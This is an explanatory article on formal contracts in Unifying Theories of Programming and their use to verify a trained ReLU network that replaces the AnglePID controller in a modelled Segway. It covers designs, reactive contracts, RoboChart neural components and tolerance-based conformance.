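# Formal contracts for neural network controllers in reactive robots

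## What is a design, and what does the reactive extension add?

A formal contract for a piece of software states mathematically what the software may assume about its inputs and surroundings, and what it must deliver when those assumptions hold. Engineers use contracts to check a large system one component at a time. Once each component meets its own contract, they can work out the behaviour of the whole system from the contracts alone. This approach suits robot software, which usually consists of several components that run side by side and exchange messages. It is harder to apply when a component is a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes from training and no programmer wrote it down.

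A small example is the control software of the Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance itself. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, by Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, models this software as a loop. Sensors report the vehicle's angle, a component computes a correction, the software updates the speeds of the two motors, the vehicle moves, and the sensors report again. In the original model, a conventional component called AnglePID computed the correction by multiplying an error value by one constant and a difference value by another, then adding the results. In 2023 the three researchers, from the RoboStar group at the University of York, replaced AnglePID with a trained network. The network has the same connections to the rest of the software, with two inputs and one output.

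Anyone who can read AnglePID's formula can write a contract for it. This raises the question of what contract a component can have when, like the network, it has a formula that nobody chose.

A neural controller is a trained network that turns sensor or error values into commands for a robot. *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2024) notes that networks can learn complicated non-linear relations from data, combine readings from many sensors, and run quickly on parallel hardware. It also notes that they need a large amount of training data, may be unstable, and learn behaviour that people find hard to interpret. Many robots therefore use networks for particular jobs and conventional controllers for task planning and safety-critical operations.

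### A trained network as a function

A network like the Segway's consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies every output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, adds a number called a bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The York group uses the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The network is called "feed-forward" because data move only from the inputs through the layers to the outputs.

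In an example from the 2023 paper, a layer of two nodes receives the inputs 1 and 1. All the weights are 0.5, and the biases are 0.75 and 0.8. The first node computes 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75, and the second computes 1.8. Both totals are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.

Training picks the weights and biases to fit a set of data. After that they stay fixed, and the network is a mathematical function F from n input numbers to m output numbers. It has no memory, so the same inputs always give the same outputs. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the Segway whose network has two inputs, one hidden node and one output node. Three weights, two biases, and a rescaling of the inputs and outputs fully determine the function this network computes.

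A trained network usually lacks a reason for each of its numbers. The 2024 talk gives an example where each number has one, a one-neuron motor controller. Its input is a voltage between 0 and 1 that represents the slope of the floor, and its output is the voltage for the motor. The weight is 5, to stretch the input over the motor's range, and the bias is 1, because the motor needs at least 1 volt to start moving. An engineer could read the contract directly from these two numbers, but not from several layers of trained weights, although the function is just as exact.

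ReLU also makes proofs easier. Each node either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero, so the network is piecewise linear, and linear functions are easier to reason about than smooth curves such as the sigmoid.

### Programs and specifications as predicates

The York group takes its theory of contracts from Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), a framework that Tony Hoare and He Jifeng published as a book in 1998. They wanted one mathematical setting for very different kinds of programming languages. They treat every program and specification as a predicate, meaning a formula that is true of some observations and false of others. A plain name such as x stands for the value of a variable before the program runs, and x' for its value afterwards. In a program with the variables x and y, the assignment x := x + 1 becomes the predicate x' = x + 1 ∧ y' = y.

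Some formulas describe things that could not happen, so each theory within UTP has healthiness conditions that exclude them. *UTP by Example* (Woodcock and Foster, 2017) illustrates this with Boyle's law. Suppose we observe a gas's pressure p, volume V and temperature k, in units where the law is p × V = k. A predicate with p = 10, V = 5 and k = 100 breaks the law. Woodcock and Foster define a function that keeps the pressure and volume but sets the temperature to p × V, which here is 50. Applying the function a second time changes nothing, and the healthy predicates are those it leaves unchanged.

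Because programs and specifications are the same kind of object, correctness can be defined as implication. A program Q refines a specification P, written P ⊑ Q, when Q ⇒ P holds for all values of the variables, so that the specification allows every behaviour of the program. Woodcock and Cavalcanti, in *A Tutorial Introduction to Designs in Unifying Theories of Programming*, give the example x' > x ∧ y' = y, which requires x to grow and y to stay the same. This specification leaves the size of the increase to the program, so x := x + 1 and x := x + 7 both refine it.

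Plain predicates of this sort give wrong results for programs that never finish. The theory gives an endless loop the predicate true, which allows any outcome. If the assignment x := c follows the loop, Woodcock and Cavalcanti calculate that the predicate for the pair is x' = c, as if the program had left the loop and carried on. They call this "rather disconcerting", and Hoare and He introduced designs to solve this problem.

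### Designs

A design adds two Boolean observations to the program's own variables. The first, ok, is true if the program has started. The second, ok', is true if it has terminated. The design with precondition P and postcondition Q is

P ⊢ Q, defined as (ok ∧ P) ⇒ (ok' ∧ Q).

A design P ⊢ Q means that if the program starts in a state that satisfies P, it terminates, and Q holds when it does. *Unifying Theories of Reactive Design Contracts* (Foster, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2017) gives the minimal example true ⊢ x' = 1. A program that meets this design finishes with x equal to 1 once it is started. If it is never started, x can have any value.

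The definition divides responsibility between two parties. Cavalcanti and Woodcock explain in *A Tutorial Introduction to CSP in Unifying Theories of Programming* that the implementer may rely on the precondition and on the program having started, and must in return ensure that the program terminates and establishes the postcondition. If the precondition fails, the left side of the implication is false and the whole formula is true whatever happens next, so the program may return a wrong answer or no answer.

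The new definition fixes the problem with loops. An endless loop followed by any design is still as bad as the loop alone, because the later program never receives a true ok.

Refinement between designs has its own rule, which follows from the definition. The design P₂ ⊢ Q₂ refines the design P₁ ⊢ Q₁ exactly when two conditions hold for all values of the variables:

1. P₁ ⇒ P₂. The refined design works in every situation in which the original had to work, and perhaps in more. Its precondition is weaker or the same.
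2. P₁ ∧ Q₂ ⇒ Q₁. Wherever the original precondition holds, the refined result is at least as specific as the original one. Outside that region the original imposed nothing, so there is nothing to compare.

The design false ⊢ true is at one end of the ordering. It requires nothing of a program, so every program refines it. The design true ⊢ false, called miracle in the literature, is at the other end. It refines every specification, but no computer can run it because it would have to terminate in an impossible state.

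### A network with one neuron

A network with one input, one node and one output is enough to show the rule at work. Let the weight be 2 and the bias 0.05, so that

y = ReLU(2x + 0.05).

Suppose that an engineer needs a component to double its input, expects inputs between 0 and 1, and can accept an error of 0.1. The corresponding design is

0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ⊢ |y' − 2x| ≤ 0.1.

The network is also a design. It accepts any number as input and always terminates, because evaluating it takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions. Its design is therefore true ⊢ y' = ReLU(2x + 0.05). This refines the engineer's design because both conditions of the rule hold. The first condition, that 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 implies true, holds because everything implies true. The second holds because, when x is between 0 and 1, 2x + 0.05 is positive, so ReLU has no effect and y' = 2x + 0.05, which differs from 2x by 0.05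 and is therefore within 0.1 of it.

This short argument covers every real number in the interval, which testing a thousand inputs would not do. The algebra for one neuron fits in a line, but a network of useful size needs a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs or finds an input that refutes it.

At x = −1, the sum is 2 × (−1) + 0.05 = −1.95, which ReLU turns into 0. The doubled input is −2, so the output is off by 2, twenty times the tolerance. The design's assumption fails at x = −1, so it permits any output there, including this one.

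The network also refines the stronger design x ≥ −0.05 ⊢ |y' − 2x| ≤ 0.1, whose precondition is weaker than the original one. For negative x down to −0.025, the sum is still not negative and the error stays at 0.05. Below that, the output is 0 and the error is 2|x|, which reaches 0.1 at x = −0.05. The network does not refine the design with the precondition −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the input −1 is a counterexample. If retraining moved the bias from 0.05 to 0.15, the network would no longer refine even the original design, because the error would be 0.15 at every point of the original interval.

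Even a poor network can satisfy a contract with a narrow precondition, but the risk then moves to whichever component supplies the input. Cavalcanti and Woodcock give a law for running one design after another, under which the pair has a usable precondition only if the first design's result cannot fall outside the second design's assumption. If a component with the design true ⊢ 0 ≤ x' ≤ 1 limits the one-neuron network's input to the range from 0 to 1, the combination works from every starting state. If the component guarantees only −0.5 ≤ x' ≤ 1, then under the law the combination has the precondition false. The two contracts alone then guarantee nothing about the output, even though the network would have done well on most inputs.

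### Programs that never finish

A design completely describes one evaluation of a network, but a robot's controller repeatedly reads its inputs and sends a command for as long as the robot is switched on. Such a program never makes ok' true, so it can refine a design only if the design's precondition is false in every state. A controller that keeps a Segway upright for a year therefore refines exactly the same designs as a program that freezes in the first second.

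Cavalcanti and Woodcock identify the cause: a final state is not enough to characterise a program that interacts with its environment, and many such programs have no final state. What matters is the interaction. UTP describes it with events, which are single, instantaneous communications such as "the error value 0.2 arrives". The notion comes from CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), Hoare's formal language for programs that run in parallel and communicate. *Circus*, a related language, adds variables that a process can store and update. To cover such languages, the theory needs more observations:

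- The trace is the sequence of events so far. The variable tr holds it as it stood before the program began, tr' holds it at the moment of observation, and tt stands for the difference, the events that have occurred since the program began.
- The flag wait' is true if the program has paused until its environment does something. It is false if the program has terminated.
- The refusal set ref' contains events that the program will not accept next.
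- The program's stored variables appear together as st before the program runs and st' afterwards.

AnglePID shows how they fit together. Before any event occurs, tt is empty, wait' is true, and the component will accept an error value. After the error value arrives, tt contains that one event and the component will accept a difference value. Once it has both inputs, it offers its output. The output event ends the cycle, and wait' is then false.

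The old flag ok' also changes meaning. Since endless running is now normal, a false ok' means divergence rather than failure to terminate. A divergent program behaves erroneously or unpredictably, for instance by computing internally forever without communicating again. When ok' is true, the program is waiting if wait' is true and has terminated if wait' is false. When ok' is false, the program has diverged, and the only certainty about its later behaviour is that it cannot erase past events.

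The theory needs refusals as well as traces because two components can have the same traces even though only one of them can freeze. Suppose that a component should accept an event a and then terminate, but a fault sometimes makes it freeze before a can happen. Its possible traces are the empty one and the one that contains a. A component without the fault has the same possible traces, since its trace is also empty until a occurs. But while the sound component waits, a is never in its refusal set, whereas the faulty one may refuse every event. In a balancing robot, refusals therefore distinguish a controller that will accept the next sensor reading from one that may have locked up.

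Three healthiness conditions keep these observations sensible:

- **R1**: a program can add events to the trace but cannot change or remove earlier ones.
- **R2**: a program's behaviour does not depend on the events that happened before it began.
- **R3**: a program does nothing until the program before it in the sequence has finished.

### The reactive contract

A reactive contract is a design that satisfies these conditions and whose guarantee has two parts, one for waiting and one for termination. Foster and colleagues write it as a triple:

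[ P(st, tt) ⊢ Q(st, tt, ref') | R(st, st', tt) ]

P is the precondition, Q the pericondition and R the postcondition. The lists in parentheses show which observations each may depend on. In their 2024 talk, Attala and colleagues unfold the triple into a formula structured like an ordinary design: if ok and P hold, then ok' holds, and so does Q if wait' is true or R if it is false.

The reactive extension adds the pericondition, which describes what an observer may see while the program waits for its environment, namely which events have occurred and which ones the program may refuse. The pericondition does not mention st', because an observer cannot see the program's changes to stored variables until it terminates. The postcondition describes the trace and the stored variables at termination, much as in a design.

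In the neuron example the precondition restricted a starting value, but here it can restrict the trace too, so a contract can make assumptions about what the environment does while the program runs. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with a process that accepts either a or b, terminates after b, and diverges after a. Its precondition is that the trace does not begin with a. If the environment chooses a, it violates the precondition, and no later event can undo the violation. The theory therefore allows only preconditions for which every continuation of a forbidden trace is also forbidden.

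Refinement now involves three obligations where designs had two. To prove that a contract [Q₁ ⊢ Q₂ | Q₃] refines a specification [P₁ ⊢ P₂ | P₃], one shows that

1. P₁ ⇒ Q₁, so that the program copes with every situation that the specification covers;
2. P₁ ∧ Q₂ ⇒ P₂, so that the specification allows everything an observer can see while the program waits;
3. P₁ ∧ Q₃ ⇒ P₃, so that the specification allows every way in which the program can terminate.

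The three formulas are ordinary logic about states, traces and refusals. None of them contains ok' or wait', because the definition of the triple already handles those variables. Foster and colleagues built the theory in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof and can find some of the steps itself. Their tool calculates a program's contract from the contracts of its parts and then attempts the three proofs. Because it works with formulas instead of listing states one by one, it can handle programs with infinitely many states. This matters for robots, whose sensor readings are usually real numbers.

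The following contracts come from Foster and colleagues. The last is a specification, and the others describe processes. ⟨⟩ is the empty trace, and ⟨a⟩ is the trace with the single event a.

| Contract | Precondition | Pericondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a, then terminate | true | tt = ⟨⟩ and a is not in ref' | tt = ⟨a⟩ and st' = st |
| Terminate at once | true | false | tt = ⟨⟩ and st' = st |
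| Deadlock | true | tt = ⟨⟩, with any refusal set | false |
| Diverge after a, terminate after b | tt does not begin with a | tt = ⟨⟩ and neither a nor b is in ref' | tt = ⟨b⟩ and st' = st |
| Freedom from deadlock | true | at least one event is not in ref' | true |

The first row describes one of the simplest programs that interact with their environment. Its precondition is true because no environment can make it diverge. Its pericondition is that, while the program waits, no event has occurred and it does not refuse a. Its postcondition is that, when the program terminates, exactly one event has occurred and the stored variables have not changed. A process that terminates at once has a false pericondition because it never waits, and a deadlocked process has a false postcondition because it never terminates.

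A deadlocked process refuses every event, so nothing more can happen. The specification in the last row rules out deadlock by requiring the program to accept at least one event whenever it waits. The first process meets this specification because all three obligations hold. The first obligation holds because both preconditions are true. The second requires that if a is not in ref', then some event is not in ref', and a is such an event. The third holds because the specification's postcondition is true and so allows any way of terminating.

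The same attempt fails for the deadlocked process, because its pericondition allows a refusal set that contains every event. It also fails for the component that sometimes freezes. For the process that diverges after a, it fails at the first obligation, because the specification assumes nothing about the environment, while the process needs an environment that avoids a. The process that terminates immediately passes because it has no waiting state in which it could deadlock. Deadlock freedom is therefore a modest property, since a robot controller that quit immediately would have it.

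For a controller that repeats forever, the pericondition contains the whole guarantee. A process that repeatedly accepts the event *a* has the precondition true and the postcondition false, and its pericondition is that tt consists only of *a*'s and that *a* is not in ref'. This formula covers the state of the process after any number of events. A design has no component for such a condition. The York papers mostly reason about a single cycle of a controller, which terminates, and then repeat that cycle.

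Researchers applied this theory to robot software before they applied it to neural networks. In *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP*, Foster, Baxter and colleagues (2018) verified a component of a robot that searches for dangerous chemicals. The component is a state machine drawn in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software whose diagrams have a precise mathematical meaning. It waits for a gas reading. If the reading shows gas, the robot stops when the intensity is above a threshold and turns towards the likely source when it is below. The researchers defined the meaning of the diagrams in terms of reactive contracts and used Isabelle to prove automatically that the state machine never deadlocks. A model checker, which explores states one at a time, could have handled only a version with a small, finite set of possible readings.

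These traces record the order of events but not the time between them, so a controller could satisfy its contract and still respond too slowly to keep a vehicle upright. Foster and colleagues designed their theory to allow other kinds of trace in place of plain sequences, including ones with continuous time, but the 2024 talk still lists timed models for neural controllers as future work.

### Having a contract and knowing the right one

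A trained feed-forward network can have a contract in this theory. If the network computes the function F, the design true ⊢ y' = F(x) describes it exactly, and anyone can write this design down from the weights and biases. The York group has shown that such a network also has a reactive contract, with events for its inputs and outputs.

An exact contract like this only restates the weights, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the Segway will stay up. The contract false ⊢ true doesn't help either, because every network refines it. A useful contract lies between the two, and it has to come from a source other than the network, because someone must decide which inputs matter and which outputs are acceptable. In the neuron example, the engineer supplied both the interval and the tolerance. For the Segway, the contract comes from AnglePID, the controller the network has to replace.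 Exact refinement is still too strict for a trained network, whose outputs will almost never equal AnglePID's, so Attala and colleagues replace it with conformance, which lets output values differ by up to a tolerance ε.

Many networks in robots did not replace a component defined by a formula. A network that recognises pedestrians in camera images is a function with fixed weights, so its exact design is in principle as easy to state as any other network's, but nobody can write a predicate over pixel values that is true of exactly the images with a pedestrian. Attala and colleagues restrict their method to networks for control, and they concede that for perception "the availability of a specification is not immediate".

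## Can a trained network be written as a reactive contract?

Every trained, fully connected ReLU network has a reactive contract, and Attala and colleagues published its general form in 2023. They described the network as a collection of small processes that exchange events, as RoboChart's semantics does for the rest of a robot's software, and then derived the contract of those processes. This takes more steps than writing the contract directly from the function F, but it lets a model of the whole software include the network alongside programmed components.

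### The neural component in RoboChart

RoboChart models a robot's software as a module. The module contains a robotic platform, which lists what the hardware provides to the software, and one or more controllers, which run in parallel. In ordinary RoboChart, state machines define what each controller does. The Segway's platform provides readings of the angle, the gyroscope and the wheel speeds. The state machine BalanceSTM reads them, passes values to three small components that compute corrections for angle, speed and rotation, and sets the two motors.

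In the original model, BalanceSTM called AnglePID the way a program calls a function. Attala's doctoral thesis, *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (2023), rearranged the model so that AnglePID ran alongside BalanceSTM and exchanged events with it. The old and new models refine each other, so the change did not affect the software's behaviour. Attala could then replace AnglePID with a network without changing any of the state machines.

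The neural component is a new kind of controller that has parameters in place of a state machine. For the Segway they are:

- the activation function, ReLU;
- the layer structure ⟨1, 1⟩, meaning one hidden node and one output node;
- the weights, 1.22838 and 0.132874 into the hidden node and 0.744636 into the output node;
- the biases, 0.125424 for the hidden node and −0.107753 for the output node;
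- the input events anewError and adiff, and the output event angleOutputE.

In 2025 Attala and colleagues added position numbers and normalisation ranges to this definition. Each event has a number that fixes its position, because a network's inputs are distinguished only by their order. Engineers usually train a network on inputs rescaled to a standard range, such as 0 to 1, so the component records both that range and the real range of every input and output.

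An engineer can type the parameters into the diagram or link to a file that contains them. RoboTool, the RoboChart tool, then checks that they are consistent. For example, every node must have one weight for each output of the previous layer, and the maximum of every range must be greater than its minimum.

### From weights to processes

In CSP, processes that run in parallel pass values to each other by taking part in the same event. The network's processes use two families of events. The event layerRes.l.n.v means that node n of layer l outputs the value v, with layer 0 standing for the network's inputs. The event nodeOut.l.n.i.v means that the value v, already multiplied by its weight, reaches node n of layer l along its i-th connection. The network is built up as follows:

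1. An edge process receives one output of the previous layer, multiplies it by the weight of the connection, and sends the product on as a nodeOut event.
2. A collator process adds up the products for one node, adds the bias, applies ReLU, and outputs the result as a layerRes event.
3. A node consists of its edges and its collator in parallel. It hides the nodeOut events, so no other process can see them or block them.
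4. A layer consists of its nodes in parallel. They all take part in the output events of the previous layer, so every node receives every value.
5. The network consists of its layers in parallel. When the last layer has produced its outputs, the network starts again and waits for new inputs.

The 2025 version wraps the network in another process, the interpreter, which accepts the controller's real inputs in any order, scales them to the network's range, and scales the outputs back. The component also hides all the layerRes events, leaving only anewError, adiff and angleOutputE visible. The network runs until an event called terminate interrupts it, once all the controllers in the software have finished.

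Attala traces one cycle of the Segway network, with every weight simplified to 1 and every bias to 0, for the inputs 1 and 0:

| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| layerRes.0.1.1 | The first input is 1 |
| layerRes.0.2.0 | The second input is 0 |
| nodeOut.1.1.1.1 | The hidden node's first edge sends 1 × 1 = 1 |
| nodeOut.1.1.2.0 | The hidden node's second edge sends 0 × 1 = 0 |
| layerRes.1.1.1 | The hidden node outputs ReLU(1 + 0 + 0) = 1 |
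| nodeOut.2.1.1.1 | The output node's edge sends 1 × 1 = 1 |
| layerRes.2.1.1 | The output node outputs ReLU(1 + 0) = 1 |

BalanceSTM sees only three events: anewError with the value 1, adiff with the value 0, and angleOutputE with the value 1.

The definitions of edge, collator, node and hidden layer are the same for every network, and only the parameters differ. They are still easy to get wrong when written by hand. Both the 2023 paper and the thesis have a wrong index in the formula for an edge. Read literally, the formula makes both edges of the Segway's hidden node take the first input, so the second input has no effect. The trace above shows the intended behaviour, and the slides of the 2024 talk by Attala and colleagues have the correct index.

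The 2025 paper moves the definitions from CSP to *Circus*. FDR, the model checker for CSP, works only with a finite set of values. With *Circus*, the researchers can use Isabelle instead.

### Replacing the parallel network with a sequential one

In the parallel network, either input may arrive first and the nodes of a layer may finish in any order, so a layer of ten nodes alone has 3,628,800 possible orders. The York group therefore derived the contract from a simpler, sequential network, which accepts its inputs in a fixed order and then computes one node at a time, layer by layer.

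This replacement is sound only if the order makes no difference to the rest of the software. The order of the inner events makes no difference because the network stays deterministic when they are hidden. Hiding an event can make a process unpredictable if that event decides between two visible outcomes, but no inner event in the network does this, because each node waits for all its inputs and its output depends on their values, not on when they arrived. The inputs are visible, so they need a separate argument. Attala and colleagues consider a wrapper that accepts the inputs in any order, as the parallel network does, and passes them to the network in the fixed order. The wrapper changes neither the output values nor when the network is ready to give them.

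The thesis shows that these results rest on two kinds of evidence, although the 2023 paper describes them as proved. Attala used FDR to check that the network is deterministic and that input order does not affect the output. Attala also used it to confirm that the sequential network is equivalent to the parallel one when an extra process forces the parallel one to compute its nodes in ascending order. Attala ran this comparison "for a variety of input and layer sizes". Each check is conclusive for the network and the finite set of values it covers, but not for other sizes or for real-valued weights and inputs.

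The step from the sequential network to the contract has been proved. Attala derived the pericondition and the postcondition by hand, using the algebraic laws of reactive contracts. The derivation covers any number of inputs, layers and nodes, and any weights. The precondition rests on a model-checking result and a short general argument that the network cannot run forever without communicating, because its one recursive process always performs an event before it repeats.

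The evidence for one link between the weights and the contract therefore comes from examples. It would be surprising if the link failed for a larger network, since the reasoning about order does not depend on size. The 2024 talk also outlines a general argument. Data flow through the network from node to node, and each node computes a function defined for every input. According to Attala and colleagues, a network with this structure is deterministic and cannot deadlock or diverge. A full proof that the two versions are equivalent, perhaps by induction over the layers, would establish the link in general.

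### Testing the process model

All of this assumes that the processes describe a neural network correctly. In one of two tests of this assumption, the York group used FDR to compare a discretised version of the Segway network with the original AnglePID, and found that each refines the other. But discretising simplifies a network a great deal. With the weights and biases in the trace above, for instance, the network just adds its two inputs when neither is negative. This check is therefore better evidence about the pattern of communication than about the arithmetic.

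To test the arithmetic, Attala programmed the processes in Java with JCSP, a library that provides CSP's processes and channels. Attala also wrote versions of the network in C++ and Python and ran all three on 30,000 inputs spread evenly over the normalised range. Their outputs differed by at most 0.000001, which Attala attributes to the lower precision of the C++ version and to differences between compilers. The contract assumes exact real arithmetic, so the outputs of the network on a real robot will also differ slightly from those in the contract because of rounding.

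The Java version needed one change to the model. In CSP, a node's output reaches every node of the next layer in a single event. A JCSP communication involves only one sender and one receiver, so the Java program sends the value to each receiving node separately. Attala modelled both schemes in CSP with three senders and three receivers, and used FDR to show that they are equivalent.

### The contract

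Suppose that the network has m inputs, x₁ to xₘ. The value that node n of layer l outputs is

v(0, n) = xₙ for the inputs, and

v(l, n) = ReLU( w(l, n, 1) × v(l − 1, 1) + w(l, n, 2) × v(l − 1, 2) + … + b(l, n) ) for every later layer,

where w stands for the weights and b for the biases. These two lines are the function F, written out node by node. Let T(l, n) be the trace that contains the m input events in order, followed by the output events of all the nodes up to and including node n of layer l. The contract that Attala and colleagues give for one cycle of the network is then:

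- **Precondition:** true.
- **Pericondition:** either some inputs are still missing, the trace contains exactly the inputs received so far, and the network does not refuse the next one; or all the inputs have arrived, the trace is T(l, n) without its last event, for some node n of some layer l, and the network does not refuse that last event.
- **Postcondition:** all the inputs have arrived, and the trace is T(l, n) for the last node of the last layer.

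The 2023 paper illustrates this with its two-node layer, whose inputs are both 1 and whose nodes output 1.75 and 1.80. If these two nodes are the whole network, the pericondition allows four waiting states:

| Events so far | What the network does not refuse |
|---|---|
| None | The first input, with any value |
| The first input | The second input, with any value |
| Both inputs | The first node's output, with the value 1.75 |
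| Both inputs and the first node's output | The second node's output, with the value 1.80 |

The cycle ends after the fourth event, and the postcondition requires the final trace to contain exactly these four events in this order. The network accepts any input values, and these uniquely determine the value of each output.

This contract still includes the outputs of hidden nodes, which the other components never observe. The theory of reactive contracts had no general definition of hiding when Attala wrote the thesis, so Attala defined a hiding operation for contracts of this form. It removes the hidden events and drops every state in which the network is only waiting to perform one, since the network leaves such a state without any action from its environment. If the operation only deleted the hidden events from the traces and the sets of accepted events, these states would remain, accept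 nothing, and look like deadlocks.

The Segway network has one hidden node. With its output hidden and the remaining events renamed, the contract for one cycle is:

- **Precondition:** true.
- **Pericondition:** the trace is ⟨⟩ and the network does not refuse anewError; or the trace is ⟨anewError.x₁⟩ and it does not refuse adiff; or the trace is ⟨anewError.x₁, adiff.x₂⟩ and it does not refuse angleOutputE with the value F(x₁, x₂).
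- **Postcondition:** the trace is ⟨anewError.x₁, adiff.x₂, angleOutputE.F(x₁, x₂)⟩.

Here F includes the scaling of the inputs and the output. The contract describes the sequential network, so it does not allow a trace that begins with adiff, although the parallel network also accepts adiff before anewError. This makes no difference in the Segway, because BalanceSTM always sends anewError first.

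### What the contract guarantees

In every waiting state, there is at least one event that the network does not refuse. The contract therefore refines the deadlock-freedom specification, whatever the weights are. A badly trained network may send harmful commands to the motors, but it will not deadlock while BalanceSTM waits for its output.

The contract also has the same form as the other components' contracts, so engineers can combine them. They can then reason about the software in terms of sensor readings and motor speeds, not only the network's inputs and outputs.

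Like any exact contract, this one only restates the weights. The Segway network is small enough to show this. For normalised inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden node's total is always positive, so its ReLU has no effect. With the weights and biases from the thesis, the whole network then reduces to approximately

y = ReLU(0.915 x₁ + 0.099 x₂ − 0.014).

The network thus reacts about nine times as strongly to the error as to the difference. An engineer would need to know about the vehicle to judge whether that ratio is good. Even this summary isn't possible for a larger network, because each combination of active and inactive nodes can have its own linear formula.

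The precondition true is accurate, since the network gives a result for any numbers. But the contract therefore treats an input unlike anything in the training data the same as a familiar one. Suppose the angle error ranged from −30 to 30 degrees in training, and the component scales this range to 0 to 1. An error of 45 degrees then becomes 1.25, and the network computes an answer as usual. The component records the training range but uses it only for scaling, and the precondition does not mention it.

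An engineer who does not trust the network outside its training range can choose a contract that assumes every input is within that range. The network also meets this contract, but the component that supplies the inputs must then keep them within the range.

The contract applies to fully connected feed-forward networks of any size. The process model allows activation functions other than ReLU, and Attala and colleagues expect that convolutional networks would need only minor changes. Recurrent networks would need bigger changes because they carry information from one cycle to the next, and this contract cannot represent that memory.

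### How much of this is automatic

In 2023 the researchers still wrote the process model of a network by hand. By 2025 RoboTool generated it from the diagram:

| Step | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the component's parameters fit together | Conditions written out mathematically | Automatic |
| Produce the CSP version for FDR | By hand | Automatic |
| Produce the *Circus* version for Isabelle | Not available | Automatic |
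| Turn the processes into reactive contracts in Isabelle | By hand | Automation in progress |

The third row depends on IsaCircus, an encoding of *Circus* in Isabelle that Attala and colleagues built for this purpose. Its notation is close to that of *Circus*, so a person can compare the generated text with the published definitions line by line. IsaCircus lets Isabelle read the processes, but proofs about contracts are done in a separate Isabelle library, Isabelle/UTP. The translation between the two was unfinished in 2025, so producing the contract was the one step that still needed an expert.

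Later work from the same group automates the steps around a proof. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) starts from requirements written in restricted English. Templates turn these into formal statements, which go to FDR, Isabelle, or PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. The results become evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The case studies include a robot that removes screws and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle.

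Yan and colleagues describe controllers whose behaviour comes from state machines. For these, Isabelle works with a simplified model called a Z-Machine. Their method can update the evidence automatically when the software model changes. This would also be useful for neural controllers, because retraining a network changes its weights and therefore its exact contract, and engineers then have to repeat any proof that relied on the old contract.

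## How is a network proved to match a conventional controller?

When a network replaces a working controller that has been modelled as a state machine, the model can serve as the network's specification because its designer has already decided which outputs are acceptable. The remaining problems are to define what it means for components that exchange events to match, and to prove that the network matches the model for every input.

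### Which controllers a network can replace

A feed-forward network needs all its inputs before it can produce an output, and it keeps no state between runs. Attala and colleagues therefore restrict the method to reference controllers that work in the same way, which they call cyclic and memoryless. In each cycle, such a controller accepts all its inputs and then sends all its outputs. It repeats this cycle without terminating, and nothing in one cycle influences the next. This excludes a component that reads one sensor, acts on the reading, and only then selects whether to read another.

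A network without memory cannot replace most of the Segway's software. In *RoboStar demonstrator*, Baxter and Cavalcanti describe a timer that starts the robot's control code every 5 milliseconds. The code corrects for the angle every time, for rotation every fifth time, and for speed every tenth. BalanceSTM needs memory to count these cycles. AnglePID only multiplies and adds, so such a network can replace it.

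The general contract for a cyclic memoryless controller has the precondition true and lists the events of one cycle in order. A predicate p relates the outputs to the inputs. For AnglePID, p is

y = P × x₁ + D × x₂,

where x₁ is the error, x₂ is the difference, and P and D are constants. Despite its name, AnglePID is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. A full PID controller would also have an integral term, based on the sum of past errors.

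A derivative term usually needs memory, because the controller subtracts the previous error from the current one to find its rate of change. AnglePID receives the rate of change as an input instead. In Attala's model, BalanceSTM reads the angle and the gyroscope, which measures how fast the vehicle is tipping, and sends both values to AnglePID. Similarly, if BalanceSTM kept a running sum of the errors and sent it as a third input, a network could replace a full PID controller without storing anything itself.

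Some software models have no separate component of this kind, so engineers have to extract one by rearranging the controller, as Attala did with AnglePID. Attala and colleagues prove that if the rearranged controller refines the original, and a network matches the rearranged one with tolerance ε, then the network also matches the original with the same tolerance.

### Conformance

Conformance uses ordinary refinement, but first it loosens the specification.

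Under the 2023 definition, a network conforms to a controller if the controller's contract allows an approximation of every behaviour of the network. An approximation has the same events in the same order, the same input values, and output values that differ by less than ε. The same applies to the events the network is ready to accept. The printed formula fixes a single approximation outside the refinement, but the proofs need a separate one for each behaviour.

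The 2025 definition by Attala and colleagues avoids this problem. For a network N and a controller C, it is

N conf(ε, tc) C, defined as (Approx ε tc C) ⊑ N.

Approx turns C into a looser specification. Wherever C can send a value v on a channel in the set tc, the new specification can send any value from v − ε to v + ε. The network must then refine this specification in the ordinary sense.

The 2023 definition applied the tolerance to every output. Naming the channels lets an engineer apply it only where small errors are acceptable. For example, a component might send a motor speed on one channel and the number of an operating mode on another. A speed of 2.08 may be an acceptable substitute for 2, but the mode number must match exactly.

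### From two contracts to one inequality

AnglePID's contract for one cycle has the same form as the Segway network's, with the output value P × x₁ + D × x₂ in place of F(x₁, x₂). The three obligations for refinement therefore become simple:

1. Both preconditions are true, so there is nothing to prove.
2. While either input is missing, the network waits for the same event as AnglePID. Once it has both, it offers F(x₁, x₂), and the loosened specification allows this if the value is within ε of AnglePID's.
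3. When the cycle ends, the traces differ only in the output value, so the same comparison settles the matter.

All that remains is to show that, for all x₁ and x₂,

|F(x₁, x₂) − (P × x₁ + D × x₂)| ≤ ε.

Attala and colleagues prove that a network with any number of inputs and outputs conforms to the controller if each network output, converted back to real units, is within ε of the reference output for every input. Once this theorem is applied, the rest of the proof doesn't require reasoning about traces or refusals.

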